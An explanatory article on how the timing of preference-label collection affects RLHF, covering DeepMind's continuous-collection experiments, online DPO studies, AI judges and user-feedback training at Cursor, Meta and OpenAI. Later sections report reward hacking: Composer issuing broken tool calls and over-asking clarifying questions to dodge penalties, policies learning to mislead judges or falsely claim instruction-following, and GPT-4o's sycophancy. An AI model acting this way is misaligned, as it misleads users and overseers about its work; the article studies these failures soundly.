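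This timetable works only if the developer can retrain between deliveries, because the most useful comparisons are of responses from its own recent models. If it can't train on the labels quickly, they may be out of date before it uses them. Some teams reach the last weeks without a better model and must keep buying comparisons of responses from one they don't trust. They can't easily postpone, because data companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, particularly for mathematics and code. The length of a round in 2026 may therefore depend as much on a supplier's schedule as on how fast a policy drifts.

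Lambert describes one small contract and says larger ones can look very different. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. Human effort has moved toward writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Automatic checks can supply comparisons in areas such as mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong.

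There is little public evidence on current human labelling. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series includes the largest recent releases of human comparisons for training models. But according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and the need for comparisons of outputs from a developer's own models is poorly documented. His 2026 textbook still cites the early reports on Claude and Llama 2 as evidence that repeated rounds help.

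## Measured differences between one-off, batched and continuous collection

The companies that trained assistants in rounds never tested the alternatives on the same model. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison in March 2026, using a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma. Their best system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of one-off collection with 200,000. That system collected labels continuously, but it also chose which responses to compare, so timing explains only part of the improvement.

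### Four schemes on one model

All four versions start from the same supervised model and draw on the same 200,000 training prompts. For each prompt, a simulated labeler chooses between two responses.

| Version | Who writes the labelled responses | How the models train |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | The starting policy | The reward model trains on all the labels, then the policy trains against it |
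| Batched | The newest policy, replaced every 400 groups of 64, or 25,600 choices | Both retrain from their starting weights on all the labels so far |
| Continuous | The current policy | Both adjust after every 64 choices |
| Continuous with chosen queries | The current policy | As above, but the system picks the pair it is least sure about |

The measure of success was the win rate on 1,000 other prompts, meaning the average probability that the simulated labeler preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's. To limit overoptimization in the one-off version, the researchers saved its policy every 160 updates and kept the one with the best win rate on a separate set of prompts, so it didn't lose merely because it trained for too long.

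### Updating after every 64 choices

Shorter rounds improve batched collection, but each round retrains both models on a growing pile of labels. Seven rounds of 25,600 choices mean going through 716,800 labels, four times the number collected. Collecting the same total in rounds of 64 would mean going through about 250 million. The continuous version avoids this by adjusting the existing models:

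1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulated labeler compares two of the 16, picked at random.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices.
4. The updated reward model scores all 16 responses. The policy then trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
5. The policy trains on 64 more prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

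When the policy trains on a response Y paired with Y′, the strength of the push is:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2

If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of beating Y′, training raises the probability of Y with a signal of 0.2 and lowers the probability of Y′ with a signal of −0.2.

Earlier continuous methods improved for a while with signals like this and then collapsed. Researchers could restore a policy saved before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both gave worse results than the method Asghari and colleagues found, which adds a small positive number ε to every signal. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the two signals become 0.25 and −0.15.

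They show that this prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One likely reason is that lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't determine where that probability goes, and some of it may go to text that nobody has judged. The extra term favors text the policy already writes. In the textbook form of this algorithm, adding a constant to every signal doesn't change the average update. But this system samples each token from only the five most likely, so the constant can shift probability toward those five and away from the rest of the vocabulary.

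### Choosing which responses to compare

The fourth version attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each network separately predicts which response would win a comparison. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses, the system sends the labeler the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, it chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

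Christiano and colleagues had tried a similar idea in Atari with three reward models and gained little. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had more success with language. They kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model, so none of the gain could come from labelling an improving policy. With well-chosen queries, the system still reached high performance with far fewer labels. Both the method of estimating uncertainty and the rule for using it made a large difference, so the three networks used in Atari may have estimated uncertainty too crudely.

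### How much came from timing

One-off collection improved as labels accumulated, but batched and continuous collection did much better, and continuous collection with chosen queries did best. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the results, batched and plain continuous collection helped but still fell short of the best version. The tenfold saving in labels therefore comes from timing and query choice together. Asghari and colleagues don't state how many labels timing alone saves.

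One-off and plain continuous collection also differ in more than timing. The continuous policy trains on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the one-off policy trains on random pairs. Only the continuous update has the added ε. The researchers developed each version by trial and error, which makes the comparison fairer but makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

Comparing one-off with batched collection is a cleaner test, because the two procedures are nearly the same except for which policy generates the labelled responses. Batched collection performed better, which is good evidence that labelling a newer policy's responses helps.

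The long rounds put the batched version at a disadvantage early on. Its first new policy appeared after 25,600 choices and had learned only from labels on the starting model's responses. Labels on the new policy's responses didn't take effect until the next retraining, at 51,200 choices. At 20,000 choices, where the best system reached its headline result, the batched version had not updated at all, while the continuous versions had updated about 312 times. A shorter first round might have narrowed the early gap.

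### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels for their best system would match a billion one-off labels. This thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. They fitted each win rate with a curve:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve assumes that every method would eventually win almost all its comparisons. Extending the one-off curve to a billion labels means extrapolating to 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 labels.

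Small errors in b matter a great deal over that distance. Halving the share of lost comparisons would take 1,024 times as many labels if b were 0.10, and about 320 times as many if it were 0.12. The result at 20,000 labels doesn't depend on b.

### A simulator in place of people

The simulated labeler was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. The researchers wanted its preferences to be more complex than what the small policies could represent. It sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the response it scored lower. But the training of the reward models is based on exactly this kind of randomness, and people's mistakes are less regular.

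The same simulator supplied the win rates, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would be rated better. The fastest learner had the most opportunity to learn them.

More importantly, the simulated labels arrived instantly, followed a fixed standard and were never rushed, so the experiment left out label latency, drift and worker quality. If training paused for 30 minutes for each group of 64 labels, about as long as OpenAI's labels took in 2019, collecting 20,000 labels would add about 156 hours of waiting. Training could continue in the meantime, but the labels would then be for outputs from an older version of the policy, and Asghari and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain would remain.

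The test also gave every scheme labels of the same quality, which removed the main advantage of batched collection, that it leaves time for better labels. If people label more accurately when they work more slowly, the gap between batched and continuous collection could shrink or reverse.

### Fresh text without fresh labels

Several other experiments show large gains from "online" training, but most of them refresh only the responses. They often use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores each response by β log(π/ρ), where π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to it, and uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. The original form of DPO uses a fixed set of responses, whereas in ordinary RLHF the policy generates new ones throughout training.

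Tang and colleagues investigated this difference in 2024, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of people to relabel four public datasets. In the offline version, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on those labels. In the online version, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and then judged new responses from the policy. Both versions used the same loss, which is related to DPO's.

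Online training gave better responses for the same KL divergence from the starting model, and a higher peak. This happened even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on every response from the online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots |
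| The old responses are poor | Train offline on responses by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The preference model judges better than the policy | Compare policies' accuracy as judges with the quality of their writing | The preference model judged better, but better judges among the policies didn't write better |
| The loss works badly on old text | Imitate the better of two responses instead | The gap mostly remained, again except on Chatbot Arena |
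| The policies are too small | Use 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank only slowly |

In the shuffling test, the offline policy trained on exactly the same responses and judgments as the online policy, but in shuffled order, and lost most of the benefit of online training. A little shuffling did no harm, so the responses only had to be roughly up to date. When the policy was trained only to imitate winning responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. Order seems to matter most for losses that make one response more likely and another less likely.

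High-quality responses from a different policy were no substitute either. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, and so was something the policy might write. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models with their own responses, reports a similar result. When a smaller model supplied the responses instead, the gain over the baseline was at most 1.7 points, and often there was none. The paper attributes this to the source of the responses, not their quality. That one substitution can't fully separate the two explanations, but Tang and colleagues' test with responses from a much better policy supports the paper's.

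In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers at Meta tested how recent the training responses need to be. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that wrote the responses. A fixed reward model judged responses to general requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. The table shows the GPT-4-judged win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and the accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

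| Copy updated | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 training steps | Not tested | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | Not tested |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Occasional updates produced nearly all the gain. The mathematics results also show that old text itself hurts performance. The program's judgments don't go out of date as the policy changes, so a stale reward model can't explain why the version without updates did worse.

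These results are not evidence for continuous human labelling. The 2020 summarization models already had the benefit these experiments measure, although their reward model was frozen. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) improved on DPO by adding fresh, unlabelled responses, used only to apply the KL penalty.

DPO results may also transfer poorly to systems with a reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried continuous collection without a reward model, and their best attempt beat one-off collection but did much worse than their main system. The theoretical analysis in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that ordinary RLHF, DPO or DPO with fresh responses can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

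One result from Tang and colleagues bears directly on new labels. Their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses the preference model had learned from, and generating new text doesn't fix that.

### Why labels on the starting model run out

One-off labels can only cover what the starting model writes. Suppose it writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts. A set of 60,000 comparisons contains 120,000 responses, so it has an 11% chance of including at least one. Labels on ordinary answers still help train the policy, though. If that training makes excellent answers 100 times more likely, the next 60,000 comparisons, collected from the updated model, will contain about 12. After another improvement of the same size, they will contain about 1,200, enough for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them.

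Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that in Anthropic's 2022 training runs, the average ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the starting model's exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Because two policies can differ this much, they conclude that labels collected in advance should not be expected to be enough to learn the best policy. The ratio exaggerates the difficulty because it compares the probabilities of exact texts, and a reward model can learn from one answer how to score a similar one.

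Another experiment compared three batched rounds with one-off labels, using a preference model in place of people. The batched policy won 78% of direct comparisons with the one-off policy. But the batched method also drew four responses per prompt and used a tournament to find the best, so fresh labels were not the only difference.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this argument in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They measure coverage with a number C, which is large when the labelled responses rarely vary in the ways that matter for the best policy. To reduce the error to ε, one-off collection needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case. With fresh batches, the number grows as C × ln(1/ε), because each batch improves the policy, which in turn improves the coverage of the next batch.

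Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the one-off requirement by 100 but only doubles the batched one. The proof assumes a simple family of policies and a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It also requires each batch to exceed a threshold that depends on C, so it supports a series of large batches but not updating after every 64 labels. Two rounds are enough with a specially designed method of choosing responses.

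Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, finds a more favorable result for one-off collection. Kang asks only whether the reward model ranks the best response first, whereas Kim and colleagues require the policy's whole range of responses to be right. By Kang's measure, the expected loss from one-off collection shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

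The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends partly on Kang's main assumption that for every prompt, one response beats all the others by a clear margin. That is plausible for a question with a short correct answer, but an essay prompt has many responses of nearly equal quality. The exponential rate can also be very slow if the starting model almost never writes the best response, because an error in scoring that response would then barely affect the fit to the labels.

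Continuous collection can waste labels too. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* gives an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. Methods that favor responses whose scores are uncertain relative to the good one may take both responses in each comparison from the bad pair, so the labels don't show how either compares with the good response. In the example, one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

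The paper's remedy is to compare a response from the newest policy with one from the previous policy. Meta's annotators had already made such comparisons for Llama 2.

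## Continuous feedback from AI judges and product users

Continuous collection was hard in 2019 largely because people had to produce careful labels on the training run's schedule. Developers have since found two sources of feedback that can keep pace with training. A language model can judge each response as soon as the policy writes it, and a product's users react to its outputs anyway. Neither source is equivalent to a good paid labeler, who has read the instructions and looks at the output in order to judge it.

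### A model that judges every new pair

Guo and colleagues tested an AI judge in 2024 with a loop of three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A language model, with a prompt telling it to imitate a human labeler, picks the better one. It sees the pair in both orders and the system averages the scores, because the order can sway the judge.
3. The policy trains on that choice, using DPO or a similar loss.

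The policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2 and the judge was a large one. Each training step used 128 prompts, and the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 judgments. People would have needed about 8,500 hours to make that many judgments at two minutes each, roughly the pace of the 2020 summary comparisons.

Human raters then compared this policy with one that had trained by DPO on a fixed set of human labels:

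| Task | AI judge wins | Tie | Fixed human labels win | Average quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 against 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 against 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 against 3.57 |

Raters also chose among summaries from four policies, including two trained against frozen reward models. They picked the summary from the policy with the live judge 58% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

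These are large differences, but fresh feedback is only one possible cause. The two policies in the table also learned from different judges, and other models had written the responses that people labelled. When Guo and colleagues used a weaker judge, as small as the policy, the summaries scored 3.41, about the same as the 3.46 for fixed human labels. The clear win therefore needed a strong judge as well as fresh feedback.

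In another test, the researchers trained a reward model on the large judge's choices, froze it, and used it in place of the judge to label the policy's new responses. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained with the live judge, as judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model. The reward model may have gone out of date as the policy changed, or it may have been a poor copy of the judge from the start.

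### Whose preferences the judge carries

When an AI judge provides the feedback, no person in the loop sees the policy's responses during training. The judge evaluates them based on what it learned about human preferences in its own training and on the developer's prompt.

The judge's prompt strongly affects the trained model's responses. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer responses that were "helpful and short", the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90. When they asked for very short responses, it fell to 40. Human ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. In the 2019 system, this kind of change would have required new instructions and thousands of new labels.

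The judge's ratings also depend on criteria that nobody wrote down. Under the ordinary prompt, the policy's responses became much longer than those of the other methods. Human raters still preferred them to other responses of the same length, so the improvement was real, but part of the overall win rate may reflect a bias toward longer responses in both human and model ratings.

An AI judge also doesn't learn from the policy's mistakes, because its weights and prompt stay the same throughout the run. Its judgments are new, but a response that fools it once will probably fool it again. This makes it more like a very capable frozen reward model than the labelers in the Atari experiments, who could notice a new trick and vote against it.

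### AI judging in 2025 and 2026

AI judges have since moved from choosing between two responses toward giving scores and applying written criteria. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaced the choices in Guo and colleagues' loop with numerical rewards from the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes using a language model with rubrics, or lists of criteria, to score tasks that are hard to check automatically. The scoring model replaces a conventional reward model, which would need extensive human annotation.

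AI judges can be very cheap. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a Google model scored a small policy's responses for 50 training steps at a total cost of about $12. Each step had 32 prompts with eight responses each, so scoring one response cost roughly a tenth of a cent. Human experts had set the standard beforehand by preparing an average of 7.4 criteria for each prompt.

Judges that reason before giving a score need more compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy. They treated one large model as the true standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies against those judges.

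When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, the policies soon exploited them, and the large model's ratings fell while the training reward rose. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the large model rated very highly. But the researchers read the responses and found that these policies had learned a formula for misleading the judges. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 gave a small policy a win rate of about 90% when it judged a creative-writing benchmark, so using it as a second judge would not have exposed the problem.

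Accuracy on saved comparisons isn't a reliable guide either. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), training with the most accurate pairwise judge produced a policy that claimed to have followed the instructions but followed them less well than the model it started from. The paper's own judge can use tools to check a response instead of only reading it, which should make unsupported claims less effective.

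Asghari and colleagues' simulated labeler was also a model judging fresh samples, so their large savings in labels apply more directly to AI judges than to human labelers.

### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Product users can supply feedback without being asked. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two models on such feedback. The simpler one, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer either accepts or ignores.

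*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The policy learns directly from users' responses, without a reward model that could go out of date.

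Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. According to the company, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and most of the benefit came from interrupting them less often. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

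### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's other model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Its work is harder to score than a single suggestion. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on users' behaviour:

1. Users work with the current version, and the software records billions of tokens of their interactions.
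2. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates an update to all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that the data comes from the model being trained, or from one that is almost the same. Using older data would raise the risk of overoptimization. The feedback is also noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

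Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by assigning them to different users. With the updated version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without error margins or the number of users. The test shows whether the updated model was better, but it can't isolate the effect of the short training cycle, because no group used a model trained on the same feedback in slower rounds.

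Cursor has since replaced Composer 1.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and later replaced it with Composer 2.5.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to avoid a bad reward instead of doing better work.

The first involved invalid tool calls. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted command to read a file or run a program, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands. Composer learned to issue an invalid command on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized.

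Training encouraged broken commands even though discarded examples couldn't earn a positive reward either. This is probably because each failed attempt with a working command lowered the probability of such attempts, and some of that probability shifted to broken commands. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken commands and giving them a negative reward.

In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

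Tab has a similar option, since it earns a reward of 0 for showing nothing. Its designers chose the point at which showing nothing should score higher than showing a suggestion. Composer's reward had no such balance between asking questions and making edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of exploitation harder to hide, because they won't put up with a model that doesn't help them. This is true of failures that users notice and react to. But users were present throughout both cases, and the faulty rewards still encouraged the behaviour. Engineers had to work out what was wrong and correct the formula.

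### Hearts, thumbs and engagement

Chatbot users have fewer natural ways than programmers to show whether an answer was good. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot as feedback. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

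In a test with real users, a small weight on the new reward raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The helpfulness and safety scores fell. The model's tone became bubblier, and with too much optimization it added goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used the Love reaction to close a friendly conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate it with the end of a conversation.

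*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of 15 successive versions of a social chatbot, reports similar problems with models of user behaviour. A thumbs-up often comes at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also tend to rate the final answer but not the useful question that came before it, so a model of these ratings favours long answers over clarifying questions. Composer's reward had the opposite flaw and encouraged too many questions. Meta used predicted user reactions only to help select good responses for the policy to imitate, and did not train the policy directly on them.

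### What user ratings did to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, two days later. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

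OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a smaller role in the episode than people sometimes do. The ratings supplied one additional reward signal in an update that also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

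OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much each one contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and describes user ratings as a normal part of training its models.

The ratings may also have done harm during testing. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it.

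The episode is evidence about what user ratings measure, not a failure of continuous collection. ChatGPT had received five major updates in about a year, and neither statement describes ratings that arrived while the policy was training. A slower cycle would have had the same problem with user ratings.

### The difficulties of 2019 in a new form

Automation and scale have removed some of the obstacles that OpenAI met with GPT-2, but others have come back in a different form:

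| Difficulty in 2019 | With an AI judge | With product users |
|---|---|---|
| Training waited for labels | More hardware gives faster judgments | Data is plentiful, but each reaction takes as long as the user does |
| Workers could guess or rush | The judge doesn't get tired, but can repeat the same error on every sample | Users have no pay to protect, but few rate anything and some mislead on purpose |
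| Labelers' standards drifted | The weights and prompt stay fixed | Expectations can change as the product improves |
| One fault could spread through the whole loop | The judge adds another large system to run | Recording, rewards, training and release all have to work together |

A large volume of feedback outweighs the errors of programmers who reject good suggestions by accident. It does not correct a tendency that most users share, such as liking to be agreed with, just as more labels would not have corrected the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences.

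The reward formula now specifies much of what labelling instructions specified in 2019. Labelers told to "choose the best summary" could use common sense about what the researchers meant, but a rule that discards broken commands applies to every case, including those its designers never thought of.

Meta's chatbot also continued to need paid annotators. A reward model trained on their comparisons up to September 2024 predicted their choices 72.5% of the time on that month's test data, but only 56% to 58% on the next three batches. After training on all the data up to December, it reached about 74% on the newest batch. The prompts and annotators may have changed along with the policy, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that a few months of user data can't replace new human judgments.

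### Why five hours is still a batch

Cursor's cycle is close to continuous collection if continuity is measured by how far the policy moves before feedback affects it. The data comes from almost the same policy that trains on it. At five hours per cycle, Composer could go through about 33 versions in the week that Llama 2's annotators spent on a single batch.

The work still happens in batches. Users interact with one fixed version, and Cursor collects their responses. It then trains a new version, which must pass tests before anyone uses it. If the new version fails, the old one can stay in service while engineers look for the fault. Ziegler and colleagues wanted batches partly to allow this kind of pause.

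A pause of a few hours is enough for automatic tests but leaves people little time to read many outputs or reconsider what they are rewarding. Cursor credits its monitoring of how often Composer made edits, rather than its tests before release, with catching the excess of clarifying questions.

Longer tasks will probably lengthen the feedback cycle. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. The feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.
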